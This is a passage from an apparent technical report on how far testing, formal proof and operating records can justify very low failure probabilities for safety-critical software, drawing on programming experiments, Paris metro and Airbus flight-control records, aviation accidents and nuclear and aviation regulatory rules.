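These counts also allow a check on Littlewood and Rushby's two-channel bound. On average, a single version fails on 702 cases in a million, and two different versions picked at random fail together on about 13. Multiplying the two failure probabilities predicts 0.36, which is far too low. The bound multiplies one version's pfd by the other's probability of imperfection:

702 in a million × 21/27 = about 550 in a million.

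This is safely above 13, but hardly better than the figure for one version alone. The method helps little when most candidates for the simple channel are imperfect, as they were here.

### Thousands of answers to one puzzle

Van der Meulen and Revilla (2008), in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs*, analysed 36,123 short programs submitted as answers to one puzzle on the Online Judge, a contest website run from the University of Valladolid. The puzzle forms a sequence from a whole number by halving it if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd, and repeating this until it reaches 1. The program receives two numbers and must report the length of the longest sequence that starts anywhere between them.

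*The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (Van der Meulen, 2008) describes tests using all 2,500 pairs of numbers from 1 to 50. Of 13,575 programmers, 5,518 (41%) sent a first program that answered every pair correctly. The true share of perfect programs must be lower, because the puzzle allows numbers up to a million and these tests cannot reveal failures that occur only on larger numbers. Some programmers also seem to have submitted the same correct program under two names.

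By far the most common fault came from misreading the specification. About a third of the first programs in the groups that van der Meulen analysed gave wrong answers whenever the first number was larger than the second. Their programmers had assumed that the smaller number would come first, which the specification did not guarantee. Mistakes in the loop or in the calculation each affected only about 3%.

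The choice of programming language made little difference, because a better language does not help a programmer who has misunderstood the task. Programmers who used Pascal made far fewer mistakes in loops than those who used C or C++, because Pascal has a simpler loop statement. Yet 38% of the Pascal programmers got the program right at the first attempt, compared with 42% for C and 40% for C++.

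Among programs for the same puzzle, van der Meulen found no correlation between length and either the number of faults or the pfd. In C and C++, the correct answers to this puzzle averaged 40 lines, and those that failed on more than a tenth of the pairs averaged 34. Leaving out a case makes a program a few lines shorter. All of these programs were small, so a 100-line program may still be safer than one of 100,000 lines. But the result does suggest that being small helps mainly by making a complete examination possible, and that an assessor should give little credit for smallness without that examination.

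Most of the faulty programs failed often. Of 11,519 programs in C and C++, 5,368 were correct on all 2,500 pairs, 5,901 failed on more than a tenth of them, and only 250 failed on a tenth or fewer. Testing on a hundred randomly chosen pairs would expose almost all of the 5,901, and at least 95% of the programs that passed would be correct on every pair. By contrast, only 22% of the programs that had passed 200 tests in Knight and Leveson's experiment had no failures.

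The 95% figure also depends on the testers reading the specification correctly. If they had made the common mistake of always putting the smaller number first, more than 4,400 faulty programs would have passed along with the 5,518 correct ones. More than two in five of the programs that passed would then have been faulty.

Another puzzle on the site asks for the last non-zero digit of a factorial, the product of all whole numbers up to a given one. The most reliable of the incorrect programs all failed on the same input, 9,375, so pairing two of them would have brought no benefit. The website accepted both 3 and 8 as the answer for this input. The correct digit is 8. It can't be 3, because this factorial has more factors of 2 than of 5, so its last non-zero digit must be even. Across about sixty puzzles, pairs of fairly reliable programs failed together roughly a hundred times less often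 than a single program failed, but the gain varied widely between puzzles.

Both collections differ from the work of a professional team that verifies its code. The contestants were about 22 years old on average, and no colleague had to review their programs. A second reader would probably have caught many of the misreadings. Eventually, 83% of the contestants submitted a correct program. Knight and Leveson's students worked from a specification whose ambiguities an earlier experiment had exposed, so their results provide no evidence about wrong requirements. The kinds of mistake probably carry over to professional work better than the percentages do.

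### Faults in software with proofs

Proof can remove many faults that testing misses, but faults can remain in the parts it assumes are correct. Klein and colleagues (2009) report in *seL4* that testing and early use had exposed 16 defects in the seL4 kernel's C code before the team verified it, and that verification exposed another 144, or about one for every 60 lines. The finished proof still assumed that the compiler, the hand-written assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware were correct.

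The best-known search for faults in a verified program is the testing of the CompCert compiler. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, built a tool that generates random C programs, compiles each with several compilers and compares the results. If two compiled versions of one program behave differently, at least one compiler is wrong. In three years, they reported more than 325 faults to compiler developers. In CompCert, they found wrong results caused by the front end, which had no proof at the time, and a formal model of the PowerPC processor that omitted a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. They tested CompCert for about six years of processor time and found no fault in the optimising stages covered by its proof, although they had found faults in the optimising stages of every other compiler they tested.

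In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems in which several computers cooperate over a network. They read the code, tested it and found 16 faults. Eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk, three were in specifications, and two were in verification tools. They found no mistakes in the proved protocols. The faults discovered in Lean's kernel and compiled code in 2025 and 2026 were also in verification tools.

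| Location | Faults found |
|---|---|
| Proved part | None in CompCert's proved stages or in the three distributed systems' protocols |
| Specification or model | Three in the distributed systems; a missing size limit in CompCert's processor model |
| Unverified surroundings | Eleven in the distributed systems; wrong results from CompCert's front end |
| Tools | Two in the distributed systems' verification tools; several in Lean |

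The pattern supports Rushby's view that an assessor should worry most about the specification and the gaps around the proof. The numbers are less informative because they also depend on where people looked. For example, comparing compilers exposes wrong translations but would miss a misreading of C that all the compilers shared.

The proved parts had no known faults, but the products that people would install had at least eleven in the distributed systems alone. The second count is the relevant one for a safety channel, because a fault in the unverified code that reads the sensors can also prevent a shutdown. A small channel can have very little unverified code around it, but its size does not stop programmers from misreading the requirements. If the contest programmers who expected the smaller number first had written formal specifications, they would probably have included that assumption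 and then proved their faulty programs correct.

### From a clean record to a probability

The calculation for failure-free tests also works when each trial is a whole product instead of a single demand. Suppose that a fraction r of all products of some kind are imperfect. If the products are independent, N of them all turn out to be free of faults with probability (1 − r)ᴺ. For small r this is close to e⁻ʳᴺ, which equals 5% when rN is about 3. After a clean record, an assessor can therefore claim with 95% confidence that r is no higher than about

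3/N.

A test rig can run thousands of demands in a day, whereas a new verified product may take a team months or years.

| Comparable products, all free of faults | Upper limit on the probability of imperfection |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

CompCert's proved stages, counted as one clean product, would therefore justify only the first row. Six years of processor time make it much more credible that this compiler translates correctly, but it is still only one product. A claim of 1 in 10,000 needs about 30,000 clean products, or about 47,000 products if one of them has a fault.

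The formula also assumes that a search would find a fault in every faulty product. If it finds one in only a fraction d of them, the limit becomes 3 ÷ (N × d). The seL4 figures suggest that d might be as low as a tenth, because testing and use had found only 16 of the 160 known defects before the proof found the other 144. At that rate, an assessor would need 300,000 products with no fault found to support a limit of 1 in 10,000. This is only a rough guide, since some of the 144 defects may never have mattered in use.

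The programs may not be independent either. Thousands of them may depend on one proof checker, one compiler or one textbook's account of the physics. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that such a shared element contains an unnoticed mistake, no number of clean products built on it can bring the probability of imperfection below about 1 in 1,000, because the same mistake would be hidden in all of them.

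### Choosing comparable products

Even with 30,000 records, the assessor would have to decide which products are comparable, and the estimate depends heavily on that choice. In the two experiments, summarized in the next table, all the programs are small and all the percentages come from actual tests, but the implied probability of imperfection ranges from about 4% to 78%.

| Programs counted | Number | Share with no failure in the tests |
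|---|---|---|
| First answers to the contest puzzle | 13,575 | 41% |
| Last answers to the contest puzzle | 13,575 | 83% |
| First answers in C and C++ that failed on at most a tenth of the pairs | 5,618 | 96% |
| Interceptor programs that had passed 200 tests | 27 | 22% |

A reactor trip program resembles the contest puzzle in length and the interceptor program in purpose, but it differs from both because professionals would write it, review it and prove it correct. The assessor could look for a closer match by requiring the same industry, the same verification method and an equally experienced team, but each requirement leaves fewer records. If each of the three excluded nine-tenths of the records, the assessor would need 30 million products to end up with 30,000.

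Language models could supply more programs. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) reports that they have made programs so cheap to produce that people have begun to experiment with many programs written to one specification. An engineer could generate 30,000 versions of the trip rule and test them all. But if the same model wrote them, they might share its misreadings, as thousands of contest authors shared one. All 30,000 would also follow a single specification, so they would count as one example for an assessor who wants to know how often specifications are wrong. Knight and Leveson kept the specification fixed and varied the programmer, as did van der Meulen. The larger doubt about a verified channel is whether its specification is right. Measuring how often specifications are wrong would take thousands of different ones, each with an independent way to check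 it.

Zhao (2016), in *On the Probability of Perfection of Software-Based Systems*, uses conservative Bayesian inference. Zhao treats the behaviour of earlier, similar systems as evidence about the quality of the process that produced them, and so about a new system from the same process. With very limited prior beliefs, the method gives what Zhao calls "counter-intuitive" results, so the assessor has to state more prior beliefs to get useful results. Zhao accepts that some of the thesis's results are very conservative, but thinks they are still useful as a warning to engineers and regulators against claims based on looser reasoning.

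A simplified calculation in the same spirit shows what prior beliefs can do. Suppose an assessor is 90% sure that a development process never produces an imperfect program. In the other 10% of cases, it produces them at some unknown rate r. After N clean products, the probability that the next one is imperfect is

0.1 × r(1 − r)ᴺ ÷ [0.9 + 0.1 × (1 − r)ᴺ].

As with a single program that might be perfect, the worst value of r is an intermediate one, close to 1/N. It gives a probability of imperfection of about 0.04/N, so about 400 clean products, instead of 30,000, would be enough for a claim of 1 in 10,000.

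Almost all of that saving comes from the initial 90%. An assessor would need good reasons to believe that a process never produces an imperfect program, and there are few in the record of proved software. CompCert and the distributed systems came from unusually careful teams, yet people who searched them still found faults outside the proofs. A team that builds a much smaller channel, with almost no unverified code, might do better. But nobody has examined enough of that team's products to support a 90% chance that its process is flawless, so an assessor would have to justify the figure from the details of the process.

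## What operating records and accident reports show

Unlike the student and contest programs, a few carefully built systems have protected people for decades. Their operating records count dangerous failures in real use, which are what assessors care about. Two of the longest records come from trains in Paris and from the computers that help pilots fly Airbus aircraft.

### Paris trains with proved software

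Line 14 of the Paris metro, which opened in October 1998, has no drivers, so software has to keep the trains apart and stop them in time. The software's developers used the B method, in which engineers describe mathematically what a program must do, turn the description into code in small steps, and prove that each version still satisfies the one before. According to *Formal Methods in Safety Critical Railway Systems* (2007), they wrote over 110,000 lines of B models, which produced 86,000 lines of Ada code. After the proofs, nobody found a bug in testing or in almost nine years of service, and the software was still at version 1.0.

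Bonvoisin (2016), in *25 Years of Formal Methods at RATP*, confirmed that the software had never needed modification. Bonvoisin headed a safety division at RATP, which runs the metro. CLEARSY, which sells the proof tool, reported more than 25 years of reliability in *Extension of Line 14 of the Paris Metro* (2024), but did not say whether the software had changed since 2016. The record of the unchanged program therefore covers the 18 years to 2016.

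An even older RATP system, SACEM, has controlled trains on the regional line A since 1989. Trials on the track revealed unsafe behaviour after its validation was complete, so experts rebuilt the code as a mathematical model. They found about 20 unsafe scenarios in more than 60,000 lines and corrected them before the system entered service, according to Bonvoisin's slides for *25 years of Formal Methods at RATP* (2017). RATP has seen no unsafe behaviour in the 26 years since.

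RATP later began to prove properties of programs that its suppliers had already finished. Bonvoisin reports that every such proof revealed unsafe bugs that validation had missed. RATP is not a neutral source, because it paid for the development of the B tools and has promoted them ever since. But these discoveries suggest that the proofs contributed to the clean records, since ordinary testing had repeatedly left dangerous faults in similar software.

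By the 3/N rule, the 18 years show with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one dangerous failure every six years. Counting each train's hours separately gives a tighter limit. If an average of 20 trains ran for 20 hours a day, the total is about 2.6 million train-hours, and the limit falls to one failure in about 900,000 train-hours. The strictest level in railway safety standards requires less than one dangerous failure in 100 million hours, so the record would have to be over a hundred times longer to demonstrate it.

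### Airbus flight controls

The A320 entered service in 1988 with *fly-by-wire* controls. Its pilots send commands to computers, which move the control surfaces and keep the aircraft within safe limits. In 2012, Littlewood and Rushby wrote that Airbus flight controls with separately designed channels had been used on a massive scale with "apparently no critical failure".

The size of this exposure depends on which aircraft one counts. Airbus' *A320 Family* (2026) gives more than 44 million flight hours for the newest version, the A320neo, up to the end of January 2026. Surf Wiki, an online encyclopaedia, gives 176 million flights and 328 million hours for the whole family. Those totals are less certain because their origin is unclear, but they are plausible. Rushby and colleagues put the A320 series at over 62 million flights in 2014, and Airbus' fly-by-wire jets of all types now make more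 than 16 million flights a year. Airbus' *Accident Rates* gives more than 293 million flights for fly-by-wire jets from all manufacturers by the end of 2025.

The table applies the 3/N rule to each fleet, on the assumption that flight-control software has never caused a catastrophe in it.

| Fleet | Exposure | Upper limit on the failure rate, at 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A320neo family | 44 million hours | 68 in a billion hours |
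| Whole A320 family | 328 million hours | 9 in a billion hours |
| All fly-by-wire jets | 293 million flights | 10 in a billion flights |
| Exposure needed for the aviation target | 3 billion hours | 1 in a billion hours |

The A320 family has flown more than thirty times the 10 million hours that Rushby assumed for the whole life of a fleet, but it would need about nine times the hours it has flown to demonstrate a rate of one in a billion hours. The record compares better with a looser standard, the one accident in ten million hours that European regulators had allowed for all of an aeroplane's systems together. The upper limit that the record supports for the A320's flight-control software is about eleven times lower.

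These limits assume no failures, which Airbus' accident statistics can't confirm. Airbus reports no fatal loss of control in flight on any fly-by-wire jet in the last decade. But Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) excludes accidents due mainly to a system failure from "loss of control", and those are the accidents that matter here. The statistics also leave out accidents that investigators have not yet explained, such as the crash of a Boeing 787 that killed 260 people in June 2025. The assumption of no failures therefore rests on the fact that no investigation has attributed a catastrophe to the flight-control software.

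### What a clean record leaves out

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 was cruising in smooth air at 35,000 feet when its nose suddenly dropped. The autopilot corrected it after four or five seconds. The aircraft lost only about 100 feet, but 22 people suffered minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website that copies the records of the US accident investigators. Airbus identified the software design of the elevator and aileron computers as a possible contributing factor. *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue*, from the French investigation agency BEA, adds that the drop probably happened while control was switching from one of these computers to another.

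A month later, Airbus (2025) announced that intense solar radiation might corrupt data that the flight controls need. EASA, the European aviation safety agency, traced the weakness to a software update and ordered airlines to remove it before the next flight. AeroMorning reports that earlier versions did not have the problem. The order affected some 6,000 jets, more than half the fleet, according to industry sources cited in Reuters' *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight-control incident* (2025). The investigation continues, but EASA warns in *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) that in the worst case such a movement could stress the aircraft beyond what its structure can withstand.

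According to the headline of FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update*, the update was meant to protect against loss of control. In an online discussion among safety engineers, *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall* (2025), Daniels, who with Tudor had criticised the statistical testing of software, guessed that the developers had added a function but left its critical data unprotected against radiation. If so, a proof of the code that assumed perfect memory would have missed the fault. SACEM in Paris has some defence against this hazard because its processor uses coded data to detect corrupted values.

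Whatever the final cause, hours flown with the old version are no evidence about a new function. Suppose an update has run without a failure for a year on 6,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours. Those 18 million hours give an upper limit of about 170 failures per billion hours, almost twenty times the limit for the family as a whole. Regulators who build up confidence from one period of service to the next need to know how much of the software has stayed the same.

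Some failures also never enter the record. The JetBlue incident became known because people were hurt, but it does not count in Airbus' statistics, which cover only accidents that kill or seriously injure someone or destroy an aircraft. If a similar drop happened with everyone belted in, the crew might not report it. If airlines report only one dangerous event in ten, the true limit is ten times 3/N.

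Accident lists can also leave out problems that software corrected. Daniels describes landing-gear software for the Airbus A380 that kept three copies of critical data and restored any copy that became corrupted. The software recorded each corruption in permanent memory, but Daniels did not know how often corruption had occurred in service. Those logs could show how often the protection works and how much depends on it.

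Rare demands are harder to deal with because no reporting system can record a situation that has not happened. Suppose a metro's software mishandles a combination of faults that occurs on average once in 50 years. The metro has a 70% chance of running for 18 years without encountering that combination. If it does, a limit on failures per hour still holds as long as the future resembles the past, but the record contains no evidence about the software's probability of failure on that demand.

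### Four rules that worked as written

Bonvoisin concludes that safety-critical software "can now almost be considered as mastered", but that this is far from true of the whole railway system. The following aviation cases show the same difference. In each, fairly simple logic followed its rule, but the rule did not suit the situation.

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain with an unexpected tailwind. Its computers had to prevent reverse thrust and the spoilers, panels that reduce the wings' lift, from deploying in the air. They allowed both once the two main landing-gear legs were carrying weight, and also allowed the spoilers if the wheels were spinning faster than 72 knots. But the pilots had prepared for a crosswind and touched down on the right leg first, and the wheels slid on the water without spinning up. The left leg touched down and the spoilers came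 out about nine seconds later. The aircraft ran off the runway and hit an embankment, and two people died. The Polish investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions but also named the design of the braking logic as a factor.

A complete test of the Warsaw logic against its written rule would have found nothing wrong. An engineer might have learned more by trying to prove that the brakes always work when the aircraft is on the runway. With sliding wheels included in the model, the attempt would have turned up a case where they don't. The engineer would then have had to decide how much evidence of a landing the logic should require, since requiring less makes deployment in the air more likely.

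An assessor could reasonably count the Warsaw accident as a dangerous failure of the A320's flight controls, because a wrong requirement makes a program imperfect. With one failure instead of none, the upper limit on the failure rate for the A320 family rises from 9 to about 14 in a billion hours.

The fuel emergency on a Virgin Atlantic A340 came from rules about which computer to rely on. On 8 February 2005, the aircraft was flying from Hong Kong to London when one engine lost power and another began to falter, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch found that the outputs of the active fuel-control computer had failed, so it had stopped moving fuel to the tanks that fed the engines and could not send the proper warnings. A second computer would take over only if it appeared to be in better working order than the first. The warning system also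 suppressed a separate low-fuel warning as long as at least one fuel computer appeared to be working. The crew diverted to Amsterdam and landed safely.

Engineers who modelled each fuel computer as either working or dead could have examined every case without finding this flaw, because their model left out a computer that works but can't send its results. Thinking of that third condition was the hard part, since two computers with three possible conditions each make only nine combinations, which a model checker could have searched instantly.

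On 7 October 2008, near Learmonth, Australia, a faulty unit on a Qantas Airbus A330 sent the flight-control computers many false spikes in the readings of the angle between the wings and the airflow. When a reading suddenly jumped, the computers used the last good value for 1.2 seconds and then went back to the live readings. Some of the spikes were 1.2 seconds apart, so the computers filtered out one spike, used the next, and pushed the nose down. More than 100 people were injured, 12 of them seriously.

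The Australian Transport Safety Bureau knew of no other such case in over 28 million flight hours on A330s and A340s. Before that flight, an assessor could have used the clean record to claim that such events happen at most about once in nine million hours. The claim would have been correct, even though the flaw was in the software the whole time. Littlewood and Rushby do not treat the accident as evidence against Airbus' use of separately designed channels, because this part of the software had no separately designed backup.

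Of the four flaws, this one was the best suited to exhaustive analysis. Engineers could have used a model checker to check whether a single faulty sensor could force the nose down, allowing the sensor to send any value at any moment. The tool would have found the pair of spikes even if nobody had thought of it. Checking the code only against the description of the 1.2-second rule would have missed the flaw, because the code matched that description.

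On the Boeing 737 MAX, the mistaken assumption was about people. Boeing had added MCAS, a function that read a single sensor, to improve the aircraft's handling when its nose was high. If the reading was too high while the flaps were up and the autopilot was off, MCAS adjusted the tail to push the nose down, and it could do so again after the pilots corrected it. False readings set it off on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

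Indonesia's investigators found that the designers had expected pilots to recognise the problem and respond quickly. That assumption followed industry guidelines and made relying on a single sensor seem acceptable. A search of the code would have shown that one bad sensor could cause repeated nose-down commands, but engineers who trusted pilots to correct them might have accepted this result. It would have been better to test how ordinary pilots responded to the false reading and all the alarms it caused.

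To catch such mistakes, RATP began a project in 2016 to extend proof beyond the code by stating the safety argument for a whole train-control system mathematically and proving that it holds. Such a proof can expose a missing requirement in one part of the system, but people still have to supply the assumptions about equipment, passengers and staff.

### How often requirements are at fault

The four cases cannot show how often requirements are to blame, because they are all well-known examples of software that did what its designers had asked. *Out of Control*, a study by Britain's Health and Safety Executive, examined 34 incidents involving industrial control systems. It attributed 15 of them (44%) to the specification, seven to changes made after the system entered service, five to design and implementation, and seven to installation, operation or maintenance. Even if the incidents were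 a random sample, there are so few that the true share due to specifications could be anywhere from about 29% to 60%. The study supports the view that requirements are the most common source of failure, but not that they cause nearly all failures.

Coding faults can kill. The Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, gave six patients massive overdoses between 1985 and 1987. One of its faults was a counter that returned to zero on every 256th pass, which made the program skip a safety check. Its makers had examined the software far less carefully than RATP examined SACEM's. SACEM's history suggests that careful teams also make dangerous programming mistakes, but can remove nearly all of them with enough analysis.

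That success makes requirements look worse by comparison. Suppose a program starts with ten coding faults and five requirements faults. If a proof removes all the coding faults, the share due to requirements rises from a third to 100%, although there are still five of them. A high share therefore partly reflects successful verification. An assessor needs to know how many wrong requirements remain, and none of these records gives that number.

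Failure counts also depend on how people choose and classify cases. Airbus puts the 737 MAX in an older generation of aircraft because it lacks full fly-by-wire controls, so the two MAX crashes don't count in the record of 293 million flights. Accounts of dramatic incidents can also become exaggerated as people repeat them. In the discussion of the JetBlue incident, one engineer repeated a website's claim that the plane dropped 14,500 feet in five minutes, but investigators put the altitude lost in the event itself at about 100 feet.

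Reports of success are just as open to selection bias. If 20 railways had control software that failed dangerously once in 26 years on average, each would have an even chance of completing 18 years without such a failure, so about ten would have a clean record. Line 14's record is stronger evidence than a clean record picked from such a group, because its engineers proved the software before anyone knew how well it would perform, and RATP found the same pattern with SACEM. But an assessor would also need the records of every comparable system, including those nobody wrote about, to estimate how often such software fails.

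## What regulators accept

Regulators have to license reactors and aircraft long before anyone has 30,000 comparable products or billions of hours of service to judge by, so they have settled on rules about which claims to accept. These rules differ most for small, simple devices. If engineers had tested every combination of inputs to the three-sensor trip program and proved that it meets its specification, a British inspector would still normally refuse any claim of fewer than 1 failure in 10,000 demands. An American reviewer might agree to exclude design faults in the device from further analysis, and aviation authorities would not assign its software a failure probability.

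### Integrity levels in general industry

Many industries follow the IEC 61508 standard, which defines four *safety integrity levels* (SILs). Each level sets a range for the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of systems that are called on at most once a year, and a range for the hourly failure rate of systems that are called on more often or run continuously.

| Level | Pfd, if demands are rare | Dangerous failures per hour, otherwise |
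|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a million |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million to 1 in 10 million |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in 100 million |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in a billion |

Engineers choose the level according to how much risk the system has to remove. For hardware breakdowns, they can use the components' failure rates to calculate whether a design falls within the band. For software, the standard recommends techniques for each level, such as formal methods, defensive programming and division into modules. Following these techniques does not measure how often a program fails, so engineers who adopt every recommendation for level 4 have good reasons to trust their program but don't know that it fails less than once in 10,000 demands.

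The bottom of the level 4 band is also the strongest claim the standard allows for a single system. An introductory note says that systems less complex than programmable electronics might do better, but the standard has no band for them.

### Britain's limit of 1 in 10,000

Under *Computer Based Safety Systems* (NS-TAST-GD-046, 2023), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the owner of a computer-based system can claim a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of about 3 in 10 and has to justify any lower figure. ONR's claim limit for any single computer-based safety system is a pfd of 1 in 10,000. ONR bases this limit on current techniques and on factors such as complexity, and allows that advances in software engineering might one day support a lower one. The 2023 issue made no technical changes to the previous one, and the next major review is due in December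 2026.

Engineers cannot avoid the limit by moving the trip rule from a processor to a programmable chip, because ONR treats chips configured with a hardware description language the same way as software. It does the same with "smart" sensors, which contain a small fixed program, although it accepts that their limited functions make them easier to justify.

ONR sorts systems into three classes by their importance to safety and links each class to the levels of IEC 61508.

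| Class | Techniques that ONR expects | Pfd that ONR accepts at first | Limit with stronger evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (most important) | SIL 4 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

ONR is stricter than the general standard. For a class 1 system, it expects level 4 techniques but accepts no claimed probability of failure below 1 in 10,000, the weakest claim in the level 4 band.

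To justify these figures, the owner has to make a case in two parts. The first, which ONR calls *production excellence*, covers how the supplier specified, built and tested the system. The second, *independent confidence-building*, normally begins after the supplier has finished, when a separate team examines the final product, preferably with methods the supplier did not use. For a class 1 system, someone also has to translate the machine code back into a form people can compare with the specification, which should expose compiler errors. Strong evidence in one part can reduce what ONR asks for in the other, but both have to be sound.

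If the independent team finds a significant number of faults, the owner has to repair them, go back through the production process, establish that similar errors have not arisen elsewhere, and repeat enough of the independent checks to restore confidence. Littlewood and Rushby's rule is stricter, requiring engineers to replace a supposedly perfect channel after a single fault.

The number of failure-free tests needed to support a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 depends on the required confidence. For the safety case of an individual system, ONR wants 95% to 99% confidence, and 99% takes about 46,000 tests. For the model that combines all the risks of a plant, ONR accepts best estimates at 50% confidence, which take about 7,000 tests. By the same formula, 46,000 failure-free tests give a best estimate of about 1.5 in 100,000. ONR lets owners use such a figure in the plant model in particular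 circumstances, so the limit does not apply everywhere.

### When one computer is not enough

Some hazards require a much lower failure probability than regulators accept for a single computer-based system. At Sizewell B, the two protection systems together had to reach a failure probability of 1 in 10 million, the product of their separate targets. According to ONR, the justification relied on a claim that the secondary system was simple hardware.

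ONR considers it an open question whether anyone may multiply the claims for two complex computer systems, and cites Littlewood and Povyakalo's work on the subject. It therefore expects the second channel to be a simple hardware system if a failure could release large amounts of radioactive material and the protection has to be better than 1 in 10,000. ONR may accept two different computer systems as a special case, but the owner then needs an independent assessment of everything that could make them fail together.

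Regulators give much more credit for simplicity in this second channel than in a single program. Designers who cut the trip program from 10,000 lines to 100 still cannot claim a failure probability below 1 in 10,000. If they replace a second computer with simple wired logic, they may be able to claim 1 in 10 million for the two channels together.

ONR also prevents owners from combining weak claims into a strong one. If several low-integrity control systems each reduce the same risk a little, the owner should claim no more than about a tenfold reduction for all of them together.

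Other nuclear regulators take a similar but less strict position. *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026), from the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software, gives the positions of eleven regulators and technical organisations from nine countries, including ONR. The members require "extreme caution" for claims below 1 in 10,000 and hold that nobody can demonstrate ultra-high software reliability with current techniques. Most members, but not all, also recommend considering a simple second system without a computer. The 2026 revision updated the chapter on formal methods, among others, but not the one on reliability. The members also consider their positions applicable to new technologies such as machine learning, so the warning covers learned components too.

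Regulators do let simplicity influence how designers divide risk reduction among systems. Because a control system is usually complex, the Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software recommends claiming little reliability for it and relying mainly on simpler protection systems to reduce risk. The task force's four suggested levels for software stop at 1 in 10,000, whereas the strongest band in IEC 61508 extends to 1 in 100,000.

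### Complete testing in the United States

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) pays particular attention to faults that identical units share. Nuclear plants have redundant copies of their protection systems so that one can fail without harm. If every copy runs the same program, one design fault can make them all fail, which the NRC calls a *common-cause failure*.

NRC's *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in Depth and Diversity* (2024), known as Branch Technical Position 7-19, tells reviewers how to judge an applicant's protection against common-cause failures. The applicant can provide a different system to do the same job, rely on a control-room operator, or show that the plant would withstand the failure or that the failure adds little risk. But if a device is simple enough, the applicant may be able to rule out common-cause failure by testing and skip the rest of the analysis.

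The tests have to cover "every possible combination of inputs, including every possible sequence of inputs". They also have to cover every path through the logic, every transition between modes of operation, and readings above and below an analogue input's normal range. Testers have to determine the correct outputs in advance and check the actual outputs against them in every case. They may leave out unused inputs if the system can force them into a safe state. The NRC expects only a few relatively simple designs to be fully testable.

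The basic trip rule comes close to meeting this criterion. It has no memory, so the order of the readings makes no difference, and a complete run takes 18 minutes. The version with a noise filter, which waits for three successive high readings, is much harder to test. Three successive sets of readings can take

(2³⁰)³ = 2⁹⁰

forms, and at a million sequences a second, trying them all would take about 39 trillion years. A model checker needs only about a thousand steps. However, model checking is analysis rather than testing. The applicant would have to propose it as an "alternative approach", for which the NRC asks for a technical basis and a demonstration that the method works.

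Nuclear Automation Engineering (2020) raised a more basic objection to a similar criterion in an earlier draft. An analogue input can take infinitely many values and move between them in infinitely many ways. A finite set of tests could therefore support a judgment about less important systems, but not the stricter assessment required for the most important ones. The 2024 guidance still requires testing every combination of inputs over the whole range of an analogue signal, and it does not explain how to test infinitely many values.

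The objection is weaker once a converter has turned the signal into a number. A 10-bit converter reports every temperature as one of 1,024 values, and the program cannot distinguish two temperatures that produce the same value. Testers can therefore try every value the program could receive. They must still examine the converter separately, because it might stick at one value or respond too slowly. The point about movements between values matters mainly for programs with memory, which are difficult to test completely anyway.

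Nuclear Automation Engineering also warned that a rule covering manufacturing faults would require exhaustive tests of every unit produced, even for simple devices. The 2024 guidance covers only design defects and asks for tests on a system that accurately represents the installed one. Engineers can therefore test one representative system completely and install many copies.

Complete testing would not reveal the missing rule about sensors that lose power, and all the redundant copies would share that mistake. As another safeguard, the NRC's policy requires applicants to provide displays and manual controls in the main control room that the same fault is unlikely to disable, or to propose an equally safe alternative.

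The NRC gives no failure probability for the devices it excuses and is reluctant to accept one for other devices. Its *Response to Public Comments on Draft Standard Review Plan* records a dispute with the Nuclear Energy Institute, which represents the industry. The institute complained that the guidance pushed applicants towards assuming in their risk models that a common-cause failure was certain, and it wanted to use justified best estimates instead. The NRC staff replied that experience is still too limited to support such estimates. A reviewer may accept a cautious value below 1 if the applicant gives good technical reasons, and the staff may reconsider best estimates if future experience makes them credible.

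In another reply, the NRC staff wrote that nobody can ensure that a design is completely free of common-cause failure. This is hard to reconcile with a rule that lets applicants exclude such failure by testing. The reply was probably about digital systems in general, while the rule covers the few that can be tested completely. A reviewer who exempts such a device from further analysis is not claiming that it will never fail.

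### Software levels and simple hardware in aviation

Aviation authorities rely on DO-178C, an industry standard for aircraft software published in 2011, rather than asking manufacturers to show that software meets the one-in-a-billion target. The standard has five levels, from A, for software that could cause or contribute to a catastrophe, down to E, for software with no effect on safety.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives to satisfy |
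|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 |
| B | Hazardous | 69 |
| C | Major | 62 |
| D | Minor | 26 |
| E | None | 0 |

The higher levels also require someone other than the developer to check more of the work. Under the standard, however, safety analysts should not treat a level as a failure rate. Level A differs from level B by only two objectives and some extra independent checking, so it would be hard to argue from the list of objectives alone that level A software fails ten or a hundred times less often.

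Level A does not require exhaustive testing either. Its best-known requirement is for tests to show that each condition in a decision can independently affect the result. For the trip rule, engineers can satisfy it with six of the eight combinations of high and low readings, leaving out the two where all three sensors agree. A small program needs fewer tests and less paperwork than a large one, but it must meet the same objectives, and its small size does not justify claiming a lower failure probability.

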